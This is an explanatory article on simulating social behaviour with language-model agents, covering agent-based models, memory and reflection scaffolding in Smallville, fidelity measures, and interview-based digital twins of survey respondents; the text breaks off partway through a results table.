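# Simulating social behaviour with language-model agents: is pretraining enough without fine-tuning?

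## What it means to simulate people with a language model

Social simulation is the use of computer models to study how the decisions of many individuals add up to a collective outcome, such as a segregated city, a market price or the spread of a rumour. Since the early 2020s, researchers have built these simulations with large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. They write a description of each simulated person, place anything from two to many thousands of these people in a shared town, market or social network, and use the model to generate each person's actions. Simulations are attractive because experiments on real people are slow and expensive, and some that a government would most like to run, such as causing a drought or a bank panic, are impossible. Researchers disagree about whether the simulated people behave enough like real ones for the results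 to be useful, and about what it would take to make them do so.

### Rules written by hand

The older tool is the agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals follow rules and the researcher observes the group outcome. In one of the best-known examples, from *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) placed 138 counters of two kinds at random on a board of 208 squares. If fewer than half of a counter's neighbours on the surrounding squares were of its own kind, it moved to the nearest vacant square where at least half were. At the start, 43 counters fell short of this threshold, and the average share of like neighbours was 53 per cent for one kind and 46 per cent for the other. By the time the moving stopped, those shares had risen to about five-sixths and four-fifths. This was much more separation than the rule required, and Schelling concluded that one usually cannot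 infer individual motives from an aggregate pattern.

Everything on that board follows from rules that Schelling wrote down: what counts as a neighbour, how many must be alike, and where to go next. Until recently, researchers across the field had to encode by hand how an agent decides to cooperate, whom it talks to, what it remembers and how its preferences change, as Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. Anyone can inspect such rules, but Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* that they confine agents to narrow contexts and oversimplify what real behaviour depends on.

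A language model can take over as much or as little of a simulation as the researcher likes. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses one for a small part of Schelling's model. A single agent reads descriptions of its neighbours in ordinary language, and a language model counts how many are similar to it, while the original code does the rest. The smallest language models sometimes failed at this task. With one that could do it, the simulation ran much more slowly and gave the same result, as expected, since only one of roughly 320 agents used a language model and the rule for when agents are content had not changed. More ambitious designs have the language model make the agents' decisions.

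### One turn of one agent

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly shows a model a character's situation and memories and carries out the action the model chooses. For example, in an invented village where forty households share a well, one agent could be Ines, a villager who is about to learn that the well is running dry.

The program stores a persona, a text that tells the model whom to act as. In one persona, Ines is 52, keeps eleven goats, sits on the water committee and has not forgiven her neighbour Tomas for moving a fence. When her turn comes, the program puts her persona at the top of the prompt, the text the model receives.

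The observation, which goes below it, is that the water stood at four metres on Monday and stands at two and a half today, and that Tomas filled six buckets this morning. Ines learns about Tomas's buckets only because the researcher decided that people at the well can see one another. The environment is everything that Ines can observe or that can affect her, including the water level, the other villagers and the committee's rules.

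The program then adds memories. After a few simulated weeks Ines has hundreds of them, so the program retrieves a handful relevant to the present situation. It usually does this by turning each memory into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and picking those closest to the list for the situation. Here it finds that the committee set a limit of two buckets in the last dry summer, and that Tomas lent her hay. In many designs the model also condenses memories into a general conclusion ("Tomas helps when asked") and, in a separate step, drafts a plan. *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) describes memory, reflection and planning as the typical parts.

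The prompt ends with the possible actions. Ines may draw up to six buckets, speak to one neighbour or call a meeting. Published simulations can offer similarly few choices. In the housing model of *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), an agent can stay in its block or move to another. It can also post on a shared message board, like a message there or do nothing.

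To continue the prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to different choices on different runs. Suppose that on this run Ines draws two buckets and tells her friend Rosa that Tomas took six.

The program does the bookkeeping. It takes two buckets from the well, adds the remark to what Rosa will observe, stores the episode among Ines's memories and moves on to the next villager. Some of this bookkeeping has important effects. In the housing model, once every agent has acted, the program ranks the messages by likes and deletes the lower half, which determines what the agents read next. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) sets out the whole cycle formally and treats who acts when, and who sees what, as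 parts of the model in their own right.

In an older agent-based model, a line of code would do the language model's job, such as "if the water is below three metres, draw half as much." With a language model, the researcher still designs the rest of the turn, including the list of actions. If that list does not include digging a second well, this village will never dig one. The researcher can also reintroduce a rule through the persona. "Ines always repays a favour" is a hand-written rule in English, so we learn little if the simulation then shows reciprocity.

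Replacing a line of code with a language model also requires more computation. A 15-step run with 19,235 agents in *SocioVerse2* (2026) took about 275,000 model calls, even though the system groups similar agents to reduce the number of calls. Researchers using hand-written rules can repeat a run thousands of times with slightly different settings to see whether the result holds, but this is often impractical with language-model agents.

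### Where the behaviour comes from

What the model learned in training takes the place of the missing rule. In pretraining, developers have a model repeatedly predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, books, forums and code. After each error, they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The result is a pretrained model, or base model, which only continues text.

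Training a model to predict the next word can also teach it about social behaviour. In the sentence "He lent us his mule in the spring, so when his roof blew off, we", a model that ranks "helped" above "laughed" as the next word will predict better. Over many such passages, training favours models that have learned that people tend to return favours. Models could learn about gossip and status the same way, since stories record who told whom about whose conduct, and letters and transcripts show who defers to whom. Taillandier and colleagues speak of traces of how people reason, argue, empathise, hesitate and decide. A model's social prior, as the term is used here, is what it predicts about human social behaviour before it has seen any data from the case in question.

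Writing is a skewed record of how people behave. People write more about feuds and rescues than about daily chores like fetching water, and many people leave almost no writing behind. How well models can simulate people from this record has to be tested. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) found that base models pretrained with more computation made smaller errors in predicting survey answers, choices in psychological experiments and people's later answers in a long-running panel study. They conclude that models can learn multiple-choice simulation of this kind directly from pretraining, but they did not test agents that interact.

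Few people use a base model. Developers first post-train it to be a helpful, well-behaved assistant by showing it examples of instructions carried out well and rewarding the answers that human judges prefer. A post-trained model is much easier to use as an agent, because it will pick from a list when told to, but the people it simulates may also behave like assistants. Taillandier and colleagues worry that such models avoid the conflict and aggression that a study of polarisation needs. Ziems and colleagues chose base models for their experiments because post-training tends to narrow the spread of opinions and behaviour. A simulation that runs on a commercial chatbot therefore tests pretraining and post-training together, and if it fails, we can't tell from that alone which of them is at fault.

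Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights for a purpose, here to imitate human behaviour. A researcher might train the model on thousands of recorded decisions about shared water until it predicts them well. Prompting alone steers the model through the text it receives, without changing its weights. Prompting can also use extensive data about real people. Park and colleagues did no fine-tuning, but they interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, in the prompt of the agent representing that person.

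### What counts as getting people right

Suppose the village exists and ten of its residents have told a researcher what they would do in a drought. Six would cut back and four would carry on as before. A simulation has individual fidelity to the extent that it matches each person's answer. It has distributional fidelity if it reproduces the six-to-four split, regardless of who gives which answer. A simulation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it predicts that all ten will cut back, it gets six people right but leaves out the minority answer. If it swaps the answers of four people who would cut back with those of the four who would carry on, it reproduces the split exactly but gets eight of the ten people wrong.

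The same thing happens with real data. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tested a model with increasingly complete profiles of its respondents. On average, both the spread of answers and the individual predictions became more accurate. But on one set of media questions, expanding the profiles from two-thirds to five-sixths complete brought the spread closer to the truth and made the individual predictions worse. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites the opposite failure, in which simulated "twins" of specific survey respondents reached 87.7 per cent of the human ceiling for individual accuracy, yet their answers varied markedly less than people's answers do.

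Collective fidelity concerns the patterns that arise when people interact, such as how fast the well falls or whether the two-bucket limit becomes a norm. A simulation can reproduce these patterns even when its agents are quite poor imitations of individual people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) cites a language-model version of Schelling's model in which segregation emerged although the agents were rather alike and behaved simply. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had 625 agents on a grid play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. In this game, a player never scores less by defecting than by cooperating, but two cooperators score more than two defectors. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among human players of the same game. But individual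 cooperation rates varied much less among the agents than among the people, with standard deviations of 0.069 and 0.170, even though the agents used the model whose group curve was the closest of nine to the human curve.

Simulating individuals well does not guarantee a realistic group. For example, a simulated village may panic because every villager hears every remark at once, even if each villager's answers are flawless when given separately. Li and Tao reject the view that sufficiently human-like agents would produce realistic societies more or less by themselves.

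Most people who want a simulation want to find out what would happen if something changed. If the village fines anyone who draws more than two buckets, simulated households should change how much they draw in the same direction as real ones, and by about as much. Li and Tao call this kind of requirement counterfactual reliability. A simulation can match past behaviour without meeting it. Forty households may each draw two buckets out of habit, for fear of gossip, or because the committee counts, and last summer's record would look identical in every case. If the village abolished the committee, only the households it was holding back would draw more. Ye and colleagues add the converse requirement that a conclusion should stay the same after changes that ought not to matter, such as rewriting a persona as a bulleted list.

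### Two measures

For distributions, a common yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With *p* for the share of people who give an answer and *q* for the share in the simulation, it is the sum, over all answers, of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*). Say the question is whether one would report a neighbour who takes too much water:

People: 70% yes, 30% no. Simulation: 90% yes, 10% no.
Divergence: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154.

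The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. It would be infinite if the simulation never produced a "no", so it heavily penalises simulations that omit a minority view entirely. It is not symmetrical, since swapping the two distributions gives 0.116, and it does not measure who gave which answer.

For individuals, raw accuracy is a little unfair, because people do not repeat their own answers. Researchers therefore ask the same people the same questions twice and divide the agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

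Ines answers 100 questions twice, two weeks apart, and gives the same answer to 80 of them. Her agent matches 68 of her first answers. Dividing the agent's accuracy by Ines's own consistency gives a normalised accuracy of 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

The invented figures are close to real ones. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, Park and colleagues found that their agents matched 68.85 per cent of participants' answers, while participants repeated 81.25 per cent of their own, which again gives 0.85. Random guessing would have matched about 27 per cent of the answers, so the baseline for this score is roughly 0.33 rather than zero. A high score also doesn't show that a simulation represents the population accurately. In a later revision of the study, Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can predict each person well and still understate how much people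 differ and overstate how strongly their attitudes are correlated.

### The question

Researchers disagree about whether what a model learned from text in pretraining is enough for language-model agents to respond to one another and to their surroundings as people do. One position is that it is enough, and that prompting alone can bring out the behaviour, given a suitable persona, memory and environment. Another is that what the model learned is too generic or too distorted to represent any particular population, so researchers must add data about real people, in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The sceptical position is that human-like output, however researchers obtain it, is weak evidence that the agents would respond as people do once the circumstances change.

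## The case that prompting a pretrained model is enough

People who think prompting is enough argue that a model's training text covers a wide range of situations and people. It includes many descriptions of kitchen fires, leaking showers and party invitations, and of people who panic, tidy up or fail to reply. If the prompt describes a person, their memories and their current situation, the model can continue with something that person might well do. It can do this even for combinations of these details that nobody has written about, just as it can produce grammatical sentences that nobody has written before.

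The best-known version of this view comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which observes that language models encode a wide range of human behaviour from their training data, and that a prompt describing a narrow enough context can draw out believable behaviour. The main alternative to hand-written rules was to train agents by reward, which had produced superhuman players of StarCraft and Dota 2. Those games define what counts as winning, but nobody can specify a comparable reward for everyday life in a village. *The Energy Society* (2026), which simulates cooperation among agents struggling to survive, still gives breadth of training as the reason language models can stand in for people.

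An agent-based model needs agents that act without direct control, interact with others, respond to their surroundings and pursue goals. In their survey *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation*, Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023) argue that a language model can do all of this "without predefined explicit instructions". If the simulated world changes greatly, researchers can describe the new situation in the prompt and the agent adjusts, whereas a fixed rule would still reflect the old world. They concede that models lack knowledge of some specialised areas and make irrational decisions there, and they list fine-tuning among the remedies.

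*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which simulates an online technology forum, describes the mechanism in sociological terms. Language-model agents do what is appropriate for someone in their role, given the norms in the training text, whereas agents in economic models pick the action with the highest payoff. A forum suits this account because people there mostly just write. The study also notes that agents without experience of their own can mirror the norms people have established but can't reinterpret them independently.

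There is also a mathematical reason to expect more than stereotypes. In pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that in stories of a certain kind 70 per cent of borrowers repay a loan and 30 per cent do not. A model that gives repayment the probability *q* has an average penalty of

−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*),

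which is smallest at *q* = 0.7. There it is about 0.61, while a model that is 99 per cent sure of repayment averages 1.39. Training therefore favours a model that reproduces the split over one that always gives the usual answer. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, appeal to this property. A model trained on millions of random numbers between 0 and 1 would not keep answering 0.5, they point out, but would produce numbers from the whole range.

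The guarantee applies only to the split in the training text, which can differ from the split in real life. Post-training also replaces this penalty with a different goal, so the argument applies better to base models than to the chatbots used in most simulations.

### How a Smallville agent remembers and plans

Park and colleagues tried this in Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents with a café, a bar, a college and shops. Each agent began as one paragraph of text. John Lin's describes his job at the pharmacy, his wife and son, and the neighbours he knows and likes. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with its weights unchanged, generated the behaviour of all 25. The program stores the town as nested places and objects, and turns the relevant part into sentences such as "there is a stove in the kitchen". Each agent's record of the town covers only the places it has seen, and can go out of date after it leaves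 them.

Summarising everything an agent has observed makes its answers vague. Isabella, an agent who works at a café, answered a question about her passions with remarks on collaboration and cleanliness when the prompt summarised everything that had happened to her. Given a few well-chosen memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and about the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

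The program therefore keeps every observation in a list called the memory stream, with the time it entered the list and the time the program last retrieved it. Whenever the agent has to act, the program scores every memory:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of simulated hours since the memory was last retrieved, so it halves in just under six days. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory enters the stream. Cleaning a room gets 2, for example, and asking a crush out gets 8. Relevance is how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. The program rescales each score so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds the three scores and puts as many of the top memories into the prompt as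 will fit.

Ines, the villager at the well, can show how this works. Tomas asks her to overlook a third bucket, and her memory stream holds three entries, with invented figures:

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Rescaled sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She swept the yard | 2 | 0.990 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1.00 |
| Tomas moved the fence | 100 | 0.606 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.44 + 1 + 0.75 | 2.19 |
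| Tomas lent her hay | 240 | 0.300 | 6 | 0.80 | 0 + 0.71 + 1 | 1.71 |

If the prompt has room for only one memory, Ines recalls the fence when she answers Tomas. If memories were scored on relevance alone, she would have recalled the hay. Retrieving the fence memory also makes it count as recent, so it will score higher on recency next time. A grudge she recalls often therefore stays easy to recall.

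Smallville agents also reflect on their observations, because observations alone can lead to poor choices. When a user asked Klaus, a student, which acquaintance he would most like to spend an hour with, a version with only observations chose Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour he passed most often but hardly knew. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his interest in research. Reflection starts when the importance scores of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The program gives the model the agent's 100 latest memories and prompts it for the three most salient questions those memories could answer. For each question, the program retrieves memories, has the model draw conclusions that cite particular ones, and stores the conclusions in the memory stream. Later reflections can build on earlier ones.

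The program also has the model plan Klaus's day. Without a plan, a model given only his description and the time of day will send him to lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one, because lunch is a sensible answer each time. The model first sketches the day in five to eight parts, then breaks these into hours, and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The program stores the plan in the memory stream too.

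At every step the program also prompts the model to decide whether the agent should carry on with its plan or react to what it has just observed. The agent usually carries on, but if a user changes Isabella's stove to "burning", she turns it off and makes breakfast again, and the program rewrites the rest of her plan. If the reaction is to speak to someone, the model writes the conversation one remark at a time, using what each speaker remembers about the other.

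### The interviews and the party

To find out whether all this machinery helped, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents after two simulated days. They had 25 questions, five each on the agent's knowledge of itself, its memories, its plans, its reactions to surprises and its reflections. Besides the full program, they put the questions to three versions with parts removed. They also hired one online worker per agent to watch a replay of its life and answer in character. A hundred raters, who had watched a replay as well, then ranked the five sets of answers by how believable they were. The team converted the ranks into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live uses to rank players:

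| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full program | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Without anything from the memory stream | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without memories. Park and colleagues put the gap between the top and bottom ratings at eight standard deviations, which here measure uncertainty about a rating rather than how much the raters differed. If they used TrueSkill's usual settings, the ratings imply that raters would prefer the full program to the bare model about 93 per cent of the time, and to the version without reflection about 69 per cent of the time. The win over the crowdworkers is less impressive than it sounds, because Park and colleagues wanted a check on basic competence, did not look for skilled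 role-players, and had to replace four of the 25 sets of answers for poor quality.

Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of throwing a Valentine's Day party, gave another, Maria, a crush on Klaus, and let the town run for two days. Isabella invited people she met and decorated the café with Maria's help, and Maria asked Klaus to come with her. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party, including Isabella, and eight knew that Sam was running for mayor, which only he had known at the start. The team found the conversations in which the agents had learned this in their memories, so none of them had made it up.

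Five of the 12 agents invited to the party came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they were busy, including a painter preparing for a show, and four said they were interested but had never put the party in their plans. The share of all possible pairs of agents who knew each other (the network density) also rose, from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 of the 300 pairs to about 222.

The agents spread the invitations without a script, as the experiment set out to show. But there was no human town for comparison, so we don't know whether 13 is a realistic number. The number also depends heavily on who meets whom. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) approximated the party on a laptop, using a different model, DeepSeek, to find out how readily agents pass on an invitation and act on it. When each agent had about six acquaintances, an average of 11.4 agents heard about the party and 4.5 attended.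 About seven heard when each had four acquaintances, about 19 when each had ten, and all 25 when everyone could talk to everyone. Whether a simulation matched a real town on this measure would therefore depend on the map and the daily routines as well as on the model's social prior.

### What went wrong in the town

Some agents misunderstood how places were meant to be used. The college dormitory had a bathroom for one person, but agents walked in on each other, apparently because dormitory bathrooms usually hold several people. A few entered shops after closing time. As agents learned of more places to eat, some started having lunch in the bar, which Park and colleagues had intended for evenings. The model made these errors by filling gaps in the descriptions with what is typical, and the team thought more specific descriptions, such as "one-person bathroom", would fix many of them.

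The model's general knowledge also affected what the characters said. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor but added, with no basis, that he would make an announcement the next day. Other agents recalled only part of a memory. Tom, for example, remembered that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but was not sure there was a party.

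The agents' politeness is more troubling for anyone who wants to study conflict. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended their conversations by saying it was good talking to him, as always. Isabella rarely said no when other agents proposed a Shakespeare reading or a networking event for her party, and she eventually described herself as very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. If they are right, pretraining is not the cause, but the Smallville study did not test a base model for comparison.

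GPT-3.5 Turbo is also several generations old, so these mistakes are poor evidence about current models. A more lasting limitation is that the raters judged believability. That standard comes from animation and games, where a character should give the illusion of life, and Park and colleagues compare their agents to Disney characters. A rater can tell whether an answer fits Klaus as the replay shows him, but not whether a real student in his position would have gone to the party. The team recommends such agents for trying out early ideas and says they should never replace real people in studies.

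### Fixed weights and a great deal of scaffolding

Every version used the same model with the same weights, so the most believable version reached that level without fine-tuning. But the model on its own came last, so pretraining alone was not enough to reach it. When access to observations, planning and reflection are added in that order, they account for about half, a seventh and a third of the improvement from the worst version to the best.

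Part of the gain was built into the test, because some questions depend on remembering events. An agent without memories can't say who is running for mayor, and neither could a person with amnesia. Without her memories, Abigail denied knowing Rajiv, an acquaintance. These failures show that agents need to know what has happened to them, not that the model understands people poorly. Reflection and planning are more informative because they add no new facts about the town. The program only prompts the model to think about the facts in stages, so the conclusions still come from what the model learned in training.

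But the scaffolding contains assumptions about people. Park and colleagues assumed that memories fade at half a per cent an hour, that importance counts as much as relevance, and that people stop to reflect at 150 points. They did not fit any of these numbers to human data, yet the numbers can determine whether an agent acts on a grudge or a favour, as the case of Ines and the fence shows.

How much scaffolding an agent needs seems to depend on the setting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, states that without retrieval and reflection Smallville's agents lose coherence within hours of simulated time. Park and colleagues' comparison of versions doesn't establish this, because they never ran the reduced versions through the town, but only interviewed them using the memories of a full run. Simpler simulations may need much less scaffolding. The agents in *The Energy Society*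 have only a log of past actions, and those in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* hold short exchanges with no long-term memory.

Changing the model can matter at least as much. *Emergence World* (2026), a later platform in the same tradition, compares towns run on models from different companies. *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, gives the outcomes of five of them. Everyone survived in the Claude and Gemini towns, with no crimes in the first and 683 in the second. The GPT and Grok towns died out, and a town of mixed models ended with 352 crimes and three survivors. With only one town per model, much of the difference could be due to chance. Still, these outcomes can't all be what people would have done, and the companies presumably pretrain on much of the same public text. If so, much of the behaviour in such towns comes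 from something other than that shared text, most likely post-training.

### The same claim for surveys and games

Before Smallville, political scientists had made a similar argument using a model better suited to testing it. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used the original GPT-3, a base model. They argue that the bias people complain of in language models is really many biases, each belonging to some group of people, and that a suitable description of a person selects the right one. They use the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which a model's associations between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds mirror those of human groups. A model needs to pass four tests: readers cannot tell its answers from human ones; they can work out from an answer what kind of person gave it; the answer follows naturally from the description; and the relationships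 between background, attitudes and behaviour match those in human data.

People who write online are not a fair sample of voters, so Argyle and colleagues do not ask the model how the country will vote. The share voting for a candidate is

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | background) × P,

summed over all backgrounds. They take the backgrounds from a national survey and use the model only for the probability of a vote given a background. For each respondent they wrote a short first-person description covering, among other things, race, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They then let GPT-3 finish the sentence "In 2016, I voted for".

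GPT-3 predicted a Republican share of 39.1 per cent in 2012, against 40.4 in the survey, and 43.2 per cent in 2016, against 47.7. Its predictions matched individual votes in 85 per cent of cases in 2012 and 87 per cent in 2016. The 2020 election is a more demanding test, because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. Individual agreement rose to 89 per cent, although the predicted Republican share was six points too high. In a separate experiment, GPT-3 and real partisans each listed four words to describe the two parties. Raters thought people had written 61.2 per cent of the model's lists and 61.7 per cent of the human lists. They correctly guessed the writer's party for 52.8 per cent of the model's lists and 60.1 per cent of the human lists, both above the 33 per cent expected from random guessing.

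These are strong results for a model from 2020, but the descriptions included the respondent's party, which reveals much of the answer. Agreement was 97 per cent for strong partisans but only 53 to 62 per cent for people who lean to neither party, which is little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues note that such voters are hard for anyone to predict. They also don't claim to simulate particular individuals, and their respondents answer alone, so the study doesn't test how agents treat one another.

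Horton and colleagues make this case for economics in a paper last revised in 2026. Economists reason about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues goals rationally, and ask what he would do in a given situation. Horton and colleagues propose *Homo silicus*, a language model that a researcher can give money, information and preferences and then observe. They think models learn about economic life both from research papers, which describe findings such as loss aversion, and from the rest of their training text, in which people haggle, complain about prices and explain why they took a job.

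In their most telling experiment, Horton and colleagues tried to separate copying documented findings from learning patterns through examples. People asked to value a gamble tend to overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones. A 2024 study by Oprea found the same errors when the "gamble" paid its average value for certain, which suggests that people were struggling with the arithmetic rather than reacting to risk. Horton and colleagues gave both versions to five models, and the errors appeared in both or in neither. The stronger models mostly answered correctly, but made the human errors when their persona included the line "you are very bad at math". Horton and colleagues searched the literature for a documented link between being bad at maths and making these errors, which the models could have copied, and found none. They infer that the models learned the link from many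 examples of people working through problems, but acknowledge that only human data can settle what causes the errors in people.

Other results show that a model's choices depend heavily on the prompt. Horton and colleagues gave four models games in which one player divides money between two people. Without a persona, the models chose quite differently from human players and from one another, even though the original paper on these games was almost certainly in their training text. One tended to be selfish and the others favoured the largest total. Given a persona that cared only about fairness, only about the total or only about itself, they nearly always chose accordingly.

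Horton and colleagues looked for the mixture of these three personas that best matched the human players' choices. For GPT-4o, it was 53 per cent selfish, 37 per cent concerned with the total payoff and 10 per cent concerned with fairness. In new two-stage games, the mixtures had an average squared error of 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without personas. This is still prompting, because no model's weights changed, but the proportions were fitted to real people's choices and the personas came from an existing economic theory. Horton and colleagues accept that such simulations still need confirmation from human subjects, and regard them as closer to economic theory than to data.

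## The case for adding data about real people

People who want to add data about real people accept that language models learn a great deal about social behaviour in pretraining. But they think this knowledge describes people in general, or at best people of a certain type, and the training text may contain nothing about the individual being simulated. They therefore argue that simulating a particular person or population requires evidence about that person or population.

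Researchers can put this evidence in the prompt, as an interview or a record of past answers, or use it to fine-tune the model. If an interview in the prompt is enough, fine-tuning is unnecessary, but the social prior alone is still not enough, because the agent depends on facts that were never in the training text. Fine-tuning is the natural choice when the model is wrong about how people in general behave, which an interview with Ines would do little to correct.

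### Two hours of interview

The best-known interview-based agents are those that Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. They recruited participants using census-based quotas and paid each one $60 for the interview and a first round of tests. A program conducted the interviews by voice, following a script that sociologists had written for the American Voices Project and making up follow-up questions as it went. The script covers topics ranging from the person's life story to their views on race and policing.

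The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The team put the same questions to the agents, whose prompts contained the interview transcripts. For comparison, the team also built some agents from only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology, and others from a short paragraph the participant had written about themselves.

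On the General Social Survey, agents with interviews had a normalised accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for agents with demographic facts and 0.70 for agents with the paragraph.

### What the 85 per cent means

Participants repeated only about 81 per cent of their own answers, so an agent that is "85 per cent as accurate" as the person is still wrong about three questions in ten. Random guessing scores about 0.33 on this scale, so the useful range is from 0.33 to 1. An agent given four demographic facts covers 57 per cent of that range, and adding the interview covers another 21 per cent of it.

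Nor is 1 a strict upper limit. Suppose that Ines, whenever someone asks whether she trusts the committee, says yes nine times in ten, at random:

Normalised accuracy divides the rate at which an agent agrees with a person by the rate at which that person agrees with herself, so it can exceed 1. Suppose a woman says yes to a question with probability 0.9 each time she is asked, independently of her earlier answers. Two of her own answers then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An agent that always says yes agrees with her with probability 0.90, so its normalised accuracy is 0.90 / 0.82 ≈ 1.10.

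An agent that knew people's settled opinions could beat their own consistency, so the room for improvement may be larger than 15 points.

A high score would also mean little if the interviews had already covered the survey questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, objected that the result was hard to evaluate without knowing how similar the interview and survey questions were. In the latest version of their own paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues screened all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to something in the interview. The agents still agreed with participants 69.4 per cent of the time.

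The original agents scored almost the same with GPT-4o, a much weaker model, although the two versions used slightly different questions. The amount of text about each person also made little difference. When the team removed a random 80 per cent of every transcript, agreement fell only to 67.1 per cent. With bullet-pointed summaries in place of the transcripts, it was 68.7 per cent, so the model was mostly using the facts in an interview rather than the person's way of speaking.

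The team estimates that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, and enough information to infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. To infer this, the model has to combine the transcript with what it learned in training, so the agents still rely heavily on the social prior.

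It is less clear that interviews work better than other data about participants. In the original study, agents built from participants' other test answers did worse than interview-based agents, with a normalised accuracy of 76 per cent on the survey. An intermediate version of the paper, which Park and colleagues retitled, gave normalised figures of 83 per cent for interviews, 82 for surveys and 86 for both. In the latest version, survey answers worked as well as interviews, and combining them added about three percentage points. The change may have to do with what the survey-based agents could see. In the original comparison, the team withheld every answer in the same category as the question, whereas in the new one they withheld only the answers to the questions being asked.

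### Better on opinions than on conduct

Interviews also helped agents predict personality, which the questionnaire measures as five traits on a scale from 1 to 5. In Park and colleagues' latest version, agents given only demographic facts missed a participant's trait scores by 0.65 points on average, no better than predicting the average score for everyone. The error was 0.57 for agents given an interview and 0.47 for those given both an interview and survey answers. Participants' own scores changed by 0.30 points over two weeks.

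The games are more relevant to a simulated village, because in them one person's choice affects what another person earns. In the dictator game, for example, a player decides how to divide a sum of money with someone who has no say. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' choices differed from their own earlier ones by 0.21 on average. Agents given demographic facts were off by 0.27, those given interviews by 0.28, and those given interviews and survey answers by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone also gives an error of 0.28, so the two-hour interviews about people's lives didn't help predict how they would treat another player.

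Park and colleagues blame the model's tendency to choose whatever earns the most. They suggest that interviews show what people say they value, but not how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. If so, Ines's agent may contain a full account of her resentment of Tomas and still predict wrongly how much water she would leave him.

In the five experiments, participants showed four of the effects that earlier studies had reported, and agents given interviews showed the same four. But these agents exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 5.2, compared with 8.2 for agents given demographic facts. Researchers who relied on a fivefold exaggeration to plan a real experiment would recruit about one twenty-fifth of the people they need, because the number of participants required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

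### Twins with 500 answers

Other researchers have used long questionnaires to build digital twins, agents that represent specific real people. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) introduced a public data set of 2,058 Americans who each spent about two and a half hours answering 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. In early tests on questions held back from the same surveys, the twins' accuracy was 88 per cent of the participants' own consistency in answering them.

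Peng and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and put the same questions to their twins. They scored each twin's answer by subtracting from 1 its distance from the person's answer, as a share of the scale's range. If Ines answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the range and scores 0.833. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which measures how well the twins predict which people give higher answers than others.

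| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

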